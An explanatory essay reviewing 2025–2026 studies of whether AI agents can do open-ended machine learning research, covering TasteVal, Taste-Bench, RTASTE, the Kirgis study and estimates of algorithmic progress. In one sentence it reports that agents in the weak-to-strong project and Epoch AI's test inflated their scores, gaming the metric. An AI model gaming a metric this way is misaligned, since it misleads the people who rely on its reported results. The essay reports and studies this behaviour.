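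Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents find tuning easier than invention. They gave agents the same tasks with different instructions, asking either for a new method or for the best engineering. Three of the five models did better when asked for engineering, but the two strongest, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about equally well either way, so the conclusion applies mainly to the weaker models. The strongest models may also have done much the same thing under both instructions. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they were given, and that truly new components were rare and usually came with no explanation of why they should help.

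An earlier benchmark suggests why low average scores can mislead. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the code of five conference papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method, and asked an agent running on GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained. It succeeded in only 1 of 15 attempts, but in that attempt it also beat the method from the original paper. One success in 15 might be enough for a lab that has an automatic metric to pick it out, but without a metric somebody would have to read all 15 results to find it.

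### Two research questions with no metric

Most recent demonstrations of automated research gave agents a fixed number to improve, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a number. They gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training.

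One question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behavior, can be broken down, measured and controlled by changing the numbers inside the model. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes much less accurate on new data. A researcher could score such an alarm by how often it is right, so metrics were available for parts of the work. But the agent had to decide which data to test it on, which rival methods to compare it with and how much evidence would be convincing.

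Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for GPUs, and full internet access. They could also send their drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. The research team had to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but didn't help with the experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered the team's request for predictions, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

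The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the one on personas a 2 ("Reject") and the one on the alarm a 1 ("Strong Reject"). They did find the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, and similar to their own early ideas. The trouble came later, and Kirgis and colleagues sort it into five kinds of failure:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented the lack of an effect as a finding.
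2. They responded to criticism without creativity. When AI reviewers attacked the design of an experiment, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment.
3. They didn't go back and start again. The agent working on the alarm had rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different one, and argued instead that no such alarm could exist.
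4. They managed time and money badly. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents spent less than half of their model credits.
5. They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, for example, which would have been enough to get them rejected without a review.

The first three failures involve decisions that a competition's host usually makes or that a leaderboard makes easier. But the agents did have feedback from their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents failed to act on the important criticisms, which the reviews mixed in with many minor ones.

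Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and reported negative results. In the weak-to-strong project and Epoch AI's test, by contrast, agents inflated their scores. Agents can game a clear metric as well as work towards it.

### How much weight can two papers bear?

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and might have preferred their own approach. They also co-authored the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. However, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, which makes it less likely that bias explains the rejections.

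The set-up may also have pushed the agents towards weak results, because they had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. No human researchers attempted the same questions in six days, so the study doesn't show how people would have done with the same deadline. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed much, because neither agent used all of its resources and the experts mainly objected to the choice of experiments.

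To check whether the model or OpenClaw was to blame, they repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and saw most of the same failures. Sol did find a real dataset whose data had changed over time, a clear improvement on the mostly artificial changes in the first attempt. But it made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test one on a larger scale. The failures evidently aren't peculiar to one model, though this repeat covers only one of the two questions.

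### Open-ended work that agents do better

Agents can sometimes do well without a metric. Anthropic tracks Claude's success rate in its staff's coding sessions, and the rate on the most open-ended problems rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. That figure is uncertain because another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

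Whether an agent can tell when it has succeeded may matter more than whether it starts with a metric. Nobody gave Claude a metric for the crashing jobs, but success was still easy to recognise because the jobs would stop crashing. A researcher who has answered a question about personas gets no such clear sign. This difference may also explain why an agent running on the older Claude Opus 4.6 could build and release an iPhone app in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, since an app has to work and pass the store's checks.

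Epoch AI has tried agents on its own staff's work, where success is harder to define. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) set agents tasks that the organisation does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

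A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. None met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ a lot on work that people grade by hand. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, however, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

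That list resembles the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, which suggests that newer models still fail in these ways. But Epoch AI's staff mostly study AI rather than build it, so these tasks are only indirect evidence about machine learning engineering. Progress also seems fast. If the tasks and grading stayed the same between October and November, Fable's score rose by 17 points from one version to the next.

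### Is the missing metric to blame?

The main studies differ in much more than whether the agent had a metric:

| Task | Metric given? | Agent | Resources | Compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up training code | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated | A person reaching 4x in 4 to 8 hours | About 52x | Anthropic |
| Train a strong model with a weak teacher | Yes | Nine agents on Claude Opus 4.6 | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | Two researchers recovering 23% in 7 days | 97% of the gap | Wen and colleagues |
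| Invent a post-training method | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,000 GPU-hours | A successful published method | 15% of its gain | Owen and Bye |
| Improve one component of a system | Yes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 actions, 3 test runs | The best human methods, at 42.6 | 36.0 | Lyu and colleagues |
| Answer a research question | No | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 days, $3,000 plus GPU time | The standard of a leading conference | 2/6 and 1/6 | Kirgis and colleagues |

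The standard of comparison rises as the tasks become less like competitions. The agents in the weak-to-strong project had to beat a week's work by two people, while those in Epoch AI's test had to match an idea good enough to publish. If Wen and colleagues had compared their agents with the best method anyone might have found in several months, the agents' lead would have been smaller or might have disappeared. Grading also changes, since a program can give credit for a small gain, but a conference reviewer can reject a paper for unclear writing or poorly chosen data even if some of its results are sound.

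Differences between models explain less. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced all ten kinds of bad behavior when Chen and colleagues gave it good metrics, but it did not come close to producing an acceptable paper on either of the open questions. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly with a metric, in Epoch AI's test, and also without one. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research and development, so Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their experiments. The limits might also have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test.

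The results are evidence against the idea that an agent good at Kaggle-style tasks has learned the whole job. Agents that can train models, run experiments and repair their own machines still make poor decisions about what to test and when to stop. But none of the studies varied what the agents were trained on, so they can't show whether training on competitions left this gap, narrowed it or had nothing to do with it. They are therefore only indirect evidence about step 3 of the argument.

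They also suggest that a metric alone wouldn't close the gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol had one and still fell far short of SDPO. Lyu and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes closer to isolating the cause, because it kept the models, tasks and final metric the same. In five tasks on training language models, agents normally had three full-size test runs. In the experiment, they could instead divide the computing power of two of those among smaller trials, choosing the model size and amount of text for each. One full-size run used about as much computing power as seven runs of the smallest model on the same text.

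Human researchers generally want this kind of freedom because small trials can rule out bad ideas early. Four of the five models did worse with it. Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and its score still fell, while GPT-5.4, the only model to improve, used little. The agents had a specific number to improve, but most chose experiments that didn't help improve it.

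## Can competition-style tasks exercise research taste?

A task with a fixed metric can require good judgement about which experiments to run and what their results mean, if experiments take enough time or compute that a bad choice hurts. The best evidence is TasteVal, an October 2026 benchmark whose tasks look much like Kaggle competitions. The best model beats human experts on it. Tasks with a fixed metric can't test judgement about what to work on, because the designer has already decided that. Most existing tests of that ability measure how much a model agrees with people.

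### Which parts of taste can a fixed metric demand?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure taste in language models, divides it in nearly the same way, into strategic taste, which it compares to picking which mountain to climb, and tactical taste, which it compares to choosing how to climb it.

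The hosts of the CHAMPS competition chose the problem, but competitors still needed tactical taste. Suppose a team's model did badly on one of the eight types of coupling. The team would have to decide whether to add chemical knowledge, enlarge the model or train it for longer, and each option might take days to try. If the score then rose slightly, the team would have to judge whether the change had helped or the rise was due to chance. A competition can therefore require both experimental design, in choosing what to try, and interpretation, in judging the result.

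How much a competition-style task exercises research taste depends on how long each attempt takes. An agent that can test a thousand ideas in an hour can try them all and keep the one that scores best, which takes little taste. Developers have good reasons to make training tasks fast, as Zhou and colleagues did with their artificial competitions, but faster tasks may be easier to solve by trying everything.

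The line between choosing a problem and designing an experiment also depends on how much the task designer fixes. If the metric is the error of a whole language model and the agent may change anything, the agent has to decide whether the data, the optimizer or the architecture most needs work, and each of those is a research problem. An agent that may change only the optimizer, as in some MLS-Bench tasks, doesn't face that decision. A task with a broad enough metric can therefore exercise some choice of problems, though not the choice of metric.

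### How TasteVal separates taste from coding

Jaffe and Sherburn both worked on MLE-bench, where an agent needs coding skill as well as taste to score well. For TasteVal, they split the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model they are testing, describes experiments in words and can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment as described and reports the results. If the description leaves out something important, the Coder sends it back instead of filling the gap. Other language models check that the Researcher doesn't dictate code and that the Coder's reports contain no advice or hidden test scores.

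The eight tasks are secret to prevent contamination. They include choosing training text, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences, and making models resist hostile prompts. In each run, the Researcher can use one GPU for 40 hours, spread over at most 120 hours. It sees each submission's score on one dataset, but the final result is based on a hidden test set.

Jaffe and Sherburn published one example they left out of the benchmark. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool is raw web text, including cookie notices, spam and machine-translated pages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection with a fixed program, and the score is the model's average error over the nine languages. Each language counts equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only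 12 million of Zulu.

In the sample exchange, the Researcher starts with a baseline that gives every language the same share, about 55.5 million tokens, without any filtering. That means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher then has to decide what to try next, such as removing the spam, repeating Zulu less often or changing the order of the documents. The task provides the problem, the data and the metric, so it fits the definition of a Kaggle-style task, but most of the skill lies in choosing experiments.

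For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They directed the same Coder within the same limits. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

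### The compute multiplier

TasteVal expresses taste as the efficient use of computing time:

compute multiplier = (expert's hours to reach score s) / (model's hours to reach score s)

The hours count only time when the graphics processor is busy, and s is the lower of the two final scores. Suppose an expert finishes a task with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours, and a model passes 1.0 after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. On another task, the model uses all 40 hours and ends at 0.7, which the expert had passed after 10 hours. The multiplier is then 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine tasks with the geometric mean, which here is √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71, so this model would have less experimental taste than the expert even though it won one of the two tasks. For models far below or above the experts, they chain together comparisons with other models.

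They tested 20 models, with six attempts at each task. These are some of the results:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result relative to the expert's | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 |
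| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.37 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 | 84.8 |

At a multiplier of 2.3, Claude Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours for what took the expert 40, but the interval is wide, from about 9 to 35 hours. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 was much faster than the experts, but its final results were not much better. With the full 40 hours, it improved on a deliberately weak baseline only 1.14 times as much as they did.

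The comparison is hard on the models in one way, because it sets their average attempt against the best of two or more human attempts. Opus 5.5 also cost about $282 per run, including the Coder and computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. On the other hand, the experts had to work through a Coder whose code they couldn't see, which people don't normally do. The monitor rejected 5.6 of the experts' proposals per run, compared with 0.5 of Opus 5.5's, mostly because the experts' descriptions were incomplete, but rejections used no computing time.

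Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone to check whether splitting the work distorted the results. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed the Coder, so the split seems to make little difference.

Competition-style tasks can therefore exercise research taste. Doing well on TasteVal requires deciding what to try when each attempt uses part of a small budget, and the gap between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 shows how much models differ in this. But Jaffe and Sherburn used the tasks only as a test and did not train any models on them. They think recent progress may be a by-product of general improvement, since labs may not yet be training for experimental taste directly. They rate the tasks 7.5 out of 16 on METR's messiness scale, but concede that the kinds of messiness the tasks lack, such as having no clean measure of progress, are among the most important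 in frontier research.

The models were weaker at interpreting results. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any later gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. It still got a multiplier of 1.72, which suggests that careless interpretation doesn't lower the score much. To do well, a Researcher has to finish with a good model, but it doesn't have to know why the model is good.

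### No model invented anything

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked at how original the models' work was. They took 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and put each into one of four classes:

- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe, with adjusted settings.
- *Composed* submissions combine published components in a way that nobody has published as a whole.
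- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one borrowed component.
- *Invented* submissions contain at least one structural component that isn't in the literature.

None of the 540 was Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, which included ideas that had failed. Better runs contained more Composed and Modified work, while most submissions from runs with multipliers below 0.5 were Tuned. None of the human experts' submissions was Invented either; 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified.

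People who think competitions leave out what matters can point out that a model beat experts without any new ideas. A high score on TasteVal is therefore no evidence that a model could come up with new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves warn that progress may slow if further gains require them.

But the same labels also support the opposing view. If skilled people from leading labs spend a median of 67 hours on a research problem and nearly always combine known parts, then much of the purpose of experimental taste is to combine known parts well. The labels also can't show that models are unable to invent, because nobody needed an invention to do well on these problems, and someone with 40 hours on one processor would probably be unwise to risk trying to invent something.

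The exact percentages deserve some caution. There were only about two dozen human attempts, so 8% is two submissions. The percentages also depend on how strict the labeller is, since a strict enough one would find no inventions in anybody's work. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts when language models judge novelty.

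### Hiding the metric

On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring program, the validation data and all validation scores. They told the Researcher that a hidden score existed, but not how the Coder would compute it.

Without the metric, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. For Opus 5.0, the data are consistent with anything from a four-fifths drop to a slight gain. The human experts had the metric, so the lower multipliers probably understate how well the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

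When the models had no metric, they built their own test in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of the task's training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly.

This variant suggests that a developer could let agents practise part of problem framing, because a score can serve as a reward even if the agent doesn't know its formula. However, the agent would learn to guess what the designer wanted to measure. It would get no credit for thinking of a better measure, as Netflix did when it stopped judging its recommendations by predicted star ratings.

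### Would a model have taken a better next step?

Anthropic has compared people's and models' decisions in real research that had no fixed score. Its researchers reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which colleagues investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark. They picked 129 moments when the person pursued a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the person or the model had suggested the better step.

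The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

These figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In all 129 moments, the person's choice had turned out to leave room for improvement, so even a mediocre alternative had a good chance of looking better. As a check, Anthropic used 127 other moments where the person's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that rate applies to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time only if detours made up more than about two thirds of all decisions, since 0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% is roughly 50%. Nobody has reported how common detours are, but they are probably less common than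 that, because researchers who took one at two thirds of their decisions would get very little done.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were given the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict their results. A judge from the same family of models might also rate Claude's ideas more highly than people would.

### Learning from forks

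*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded outcomes instead. Agents often make several attempts at the same task, and the attempts may take different directions from a similar starting point. If one attempt succeeds and another fails, the successful one probably took the better direction. Sometimes a single attempt provides the same information, because the agent fails in one direction and then succeeds in another.

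They collected 502 such forks, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine learning research tasks, into a benchmark called Taste-Bench. A model reads the task and the work up to the fork, then chooses between two directions without seeing what happened next. Pan and colleagues asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and gave credit only if both answers were right, so random guessing scores 25%.

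The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but 21.0% when the reason for preferring one direction would emerge only after further work. In tests on two models, more reasoning before answering made almost no difference.

Some of the hard questions may be unfair, because the more promising direction can still fail, and a model with good taste would then get the question wrong. Two people who reviewed a sample agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of 172 clear judgements, but they had already seen the outcomes.

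Pan and colleagues also tried to teach this judgement to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. They told one copy which direction was better and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained another copy, which saw only the question, to produce the same reasoning and choice. The method is a variant of SDPO, the technique that agents failed to match in Epoch AI's test. On forks from engineering tasks that the trained copy had never seen, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

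They then gave the trained model's choices as advice to an untrained copy working on 41 programming tasks. Its success rate rose from 14.6% without advice to 33.7%, close to the 39.0% it reached when all the advice was correct. However, the advice concerned forks that Pan and colleagues had found in earlier attempts at the same tasks. It therefore also showed the agent where it was likely to go wrong, which nobody would know in advance on a new task.

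This is direct evidence that training can improve the judgement behind long tasks, and it gives defenders of competition-style training a better argument than medal counts do. Pan and colleagues could tell which direction was better only because each task had tests or a score. A developer could mine the records of Kaggle-style tasks in the same way and train agents on intermediate decisions as well as the final score. But the model was trained on software engineering forks and tested on software engineering too, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill carries over to research. Choosing between two given directions is also easier than thinking of a good one.

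### Choosing experiments from a new paper

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) required agents to come up with the directions themselves. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, with their code, but suggested no question or hypothesis. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. Each time, it proposed five small experiments that might show whether a direction deserved a larger study. For each experiment, it named a result in advance, such as a difference of more than 5 percentage points, and estimated the probability of getting it. It then ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A different agent attempted all of them, including the lowest-ranked.

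This produced 415 proposals, fewer than planned because one model refused one of the papers. Three language models reviewed the completed experiments, and two of them also searched for earlier work. They judged 194 of the proposals to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way that wasn't obvious. About 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models all ranked the same check first, whether they worked alone or as a team.

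The agents were worse at choosing among their own ideas than at generating them. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that the reviewers valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the agent had written down first worked about as well. Agents tended to write down the obvious ideas first and then rank their ideas in roughly the order they had written them.

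Kanke measured the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for something that happens scores 0.09. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who always gave the usual success rate. Another copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well, so the agents' own reading of the literature and code evidently did little to help them predict the results.

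No human researchers took part, so nobody knows whether people would have chosen better. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, which gave them less reason to rank carefully. Language models supplied every label, and the two that checked novelty often disagreed. One labeled 387 of the 415 proposals distinct from earlier work, while the other labeled only 298 distinct.

These agents chose a question, which Kaggle competitors never do, but only within narrow limits. Kanke had picked the paper, and each experiment had to run on one processor in under 45 minutes.

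### What remains unmeasured about choosing problems

Nobody has yet measured whether a model can choose research problems that turn out to be important. The value of a problem may take years to emerge, and it also depends on how well people carry out the work. Researchers have therefore used various substitutes:

| Substitute for a problem's value | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|
| How fast papers gather citations | *TastyBench* |
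| The next steps that a paper's authors recommend | Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* |
| What researchers published the following year | *IdeaTaste* (2026) |
| Experts' preferences between proposals | Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE* |
| The published work of one leading scholar | Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* |

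Trehan and Chopra gave eight models the goal and results of a machine learning paper and asked them to choose between two next steps, one from its authors and one from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders and picked the authors' step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 cases, where chance would give 25%. In a small pilot, ten people who saw each pair in only one order picked the authors' step 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct. Models that consistently preferred the other step may have shown poor taste or just different taste.

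For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. Before any discussion, estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues then let the researchers talk in pairs and kept only confident judgements with a clear difference between the scores. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these. The lower figure is evidence that models judge proposals differently from experts, but only in cases where experts agree, which may be the easy ones. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers wrote that it is unclear how well training for one benchmark of this kind carries over to others.

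A test from political science most clearly separates choosing questions from designing studies. Hall and Myers compared models with the published work of the political scientist Jim Snyder and found that the newest models design better studies but mostly fail to pick better questions. According to a Chinese news report, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of blind comparisons on study design, but no OpenAI model won more than half on the choice of question. The report lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the only model that did significantly better than Snyder at choosing questions. The subject isn't machine learning, and one scholar is a narrow standard, but the result suggests that a model can get good at designing studies without getting good at choosing what to study.

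*IdeaTaste* is weaker counterevidence than it first seems, because it tests whether models can predict which topics will be popular, which is different from knowing which ones deserve to be. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by six models from the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of their fields but fell far behind in concrete approaches. A model that spotted an important problem everyone else had overlooked would do badly on this test, and probably on most of the others in the table.

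The same difficulty affects smaller decisions. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) describes how to evaluate an arbitrary research decision as an open question, and instead measures how similar a model's next step is to the one human researchers took. Using this score as a reward would train agents to imitate researchers, including their mistakes.

The missing measurement also affects forecasts. In Jaffe and Sherburn's trend, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. When they put this trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But to get that result, they had to assume that the ability to choose problems, which they say they didn't measure, improves as fast as the abilities they measured.

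Records from the labs can't fill the gap yet, because people there still make these choices. Kanke cites a May 2026 METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on agents to set research agendas. Kanke suggests next giving agents and human researchers the same fixed budget, letting them divide it among their own ideas and revise their plans after the first results, and seeing who funds the better experiments. That would test how well they choose which of their own ideas to fund over days or weeks, but not whether they had picked a subject worth years of work.

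## Does progress in machine learning depend on what competitions leave out?

Most improvements in machine learning are small, and agents can already find some of them when given a metric. But a few ideas account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, and not all of them came from people trying to raise a given score. Step 5 of the argument, that competition skill moves the field forward, therefore fits the many small improvements better than the few large ones.

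### The case that progress is incremental

One objection is that choosing problems matters most, and people still do that. Anthropic replied in June 2026 that AI is "rarely advanced by 'eureka!' moments". Ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic thinks Claude excels at this work.

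This only partly supports step 5. Finding out what has broken is debugging, which usually starts without a settled problem. If Anthropic is right, routine engineering drives most progress, but routine engineering includes a lot of work that competitors don't practise.

The reply is also about how often large ideas arrive, while people who disagree care about how much those ideas add. A hundred improvements of 1% each, compounded, make a system about 2.7 times as efficient, which is a smaller gain than a single tenfold improvement. So most steps can be incremental even if most of the gain comes from one idea.

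Ilya Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and a new age of research since then, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If he is right, Anthropic's description fits the years of scaling best and may be a poor guide to the next few years.

### How much did each innovation contribute?

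Several studies have tried to divide up the gains, usually by measuring how much computing each innovation saves. If a new method needs one hour of computing to reach a result that used to take ten, its gain is 10x.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved every eight to nine months. To estimate how much each factor contributed to better performance, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what a factor adds across every possible order of adding the factors. Larger training runs accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and better algorithms for the rest. The Transformer alone improved performance as much as a 3-fold to 46-fold increase in computing would have.

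In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. The small gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7x, but the team measured only 7.9x when it combined the changes.

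They then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. They compared it with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly weak level of performance and 29 times at a stronger one. Extending these trends to the size of training runs in 2023 gives the following breakdown:

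| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360x | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so a 352-fold gain out of a 3,360-fold total has a share of log 352 divided by log 3,360, or 0.72. Two changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining changes include the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. Anthropic names it alongside the Transformer as a rare breakthrough, but Gundlach and colleagues take its gain to be only about 2x.

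The large estimates depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews an earlier version of the study, notes that it extrapolated from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude. The 352x estimate could be far off if the trend changes anywhere within that range. The experiments also left out improvements in training data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The newest text was worth 12.0x compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe was worth 3.7x.

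This doesn't contradict the finding about the Transformer, because the oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer. Between large ideas, much of the gain may come from patient work on data, as one would expect from Anthropic's account. Patel and Han mention safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training on different text and comparing results. A lab could set this up as a competition.

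But careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Patel and Han also think that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A comparison at equal computing power doesn't measure that benefit.

The large ideas also can't be cleanly separated from the routine work. The Transformer's benefit matches that of hundreds of times more computing only because labs went on to build much larger models, which took years of engineering. The same engineering would have achieved much less with the LSTM.

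### Two breakthroughs that were contest entries

Large advances can appear in competitions. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition model that Sutskever helped to develop, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. The result persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. AlexNet's basic design, the convolutional network, was more than twenty years old, but its developers succeeded in making a large one work on a large collection of pictures.

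Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 demonstrated its accuracy in CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The organisers publish a protein's amino acid sequence, collect predictions, and then reveal the shape determined in the laboratory. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* reports top scores of around 60% in the 2010s and average scores between the high 80s and low 90s for AlphaFold2 in 2020.

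Both contests were set up almost like Kaggle competitions. They rewarded an unusual approach as readily as a well-tuned ordinary one, because the score didn't depend on where the improvement came from. Working towards a fixed metric can therefore produce unusual approaches as well as tuning.

But someone had to create the contests first. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built ImageNet because they thought computer vision needed far more labelled pictures than anyone was using. CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, began in 1994. By 2020, laboratories had worked out about 170,000 protein structures over some fifty years. But framing the problem well wasn't enough, since CASP ran for 26 years before AlphaFold2 came close to solving it.

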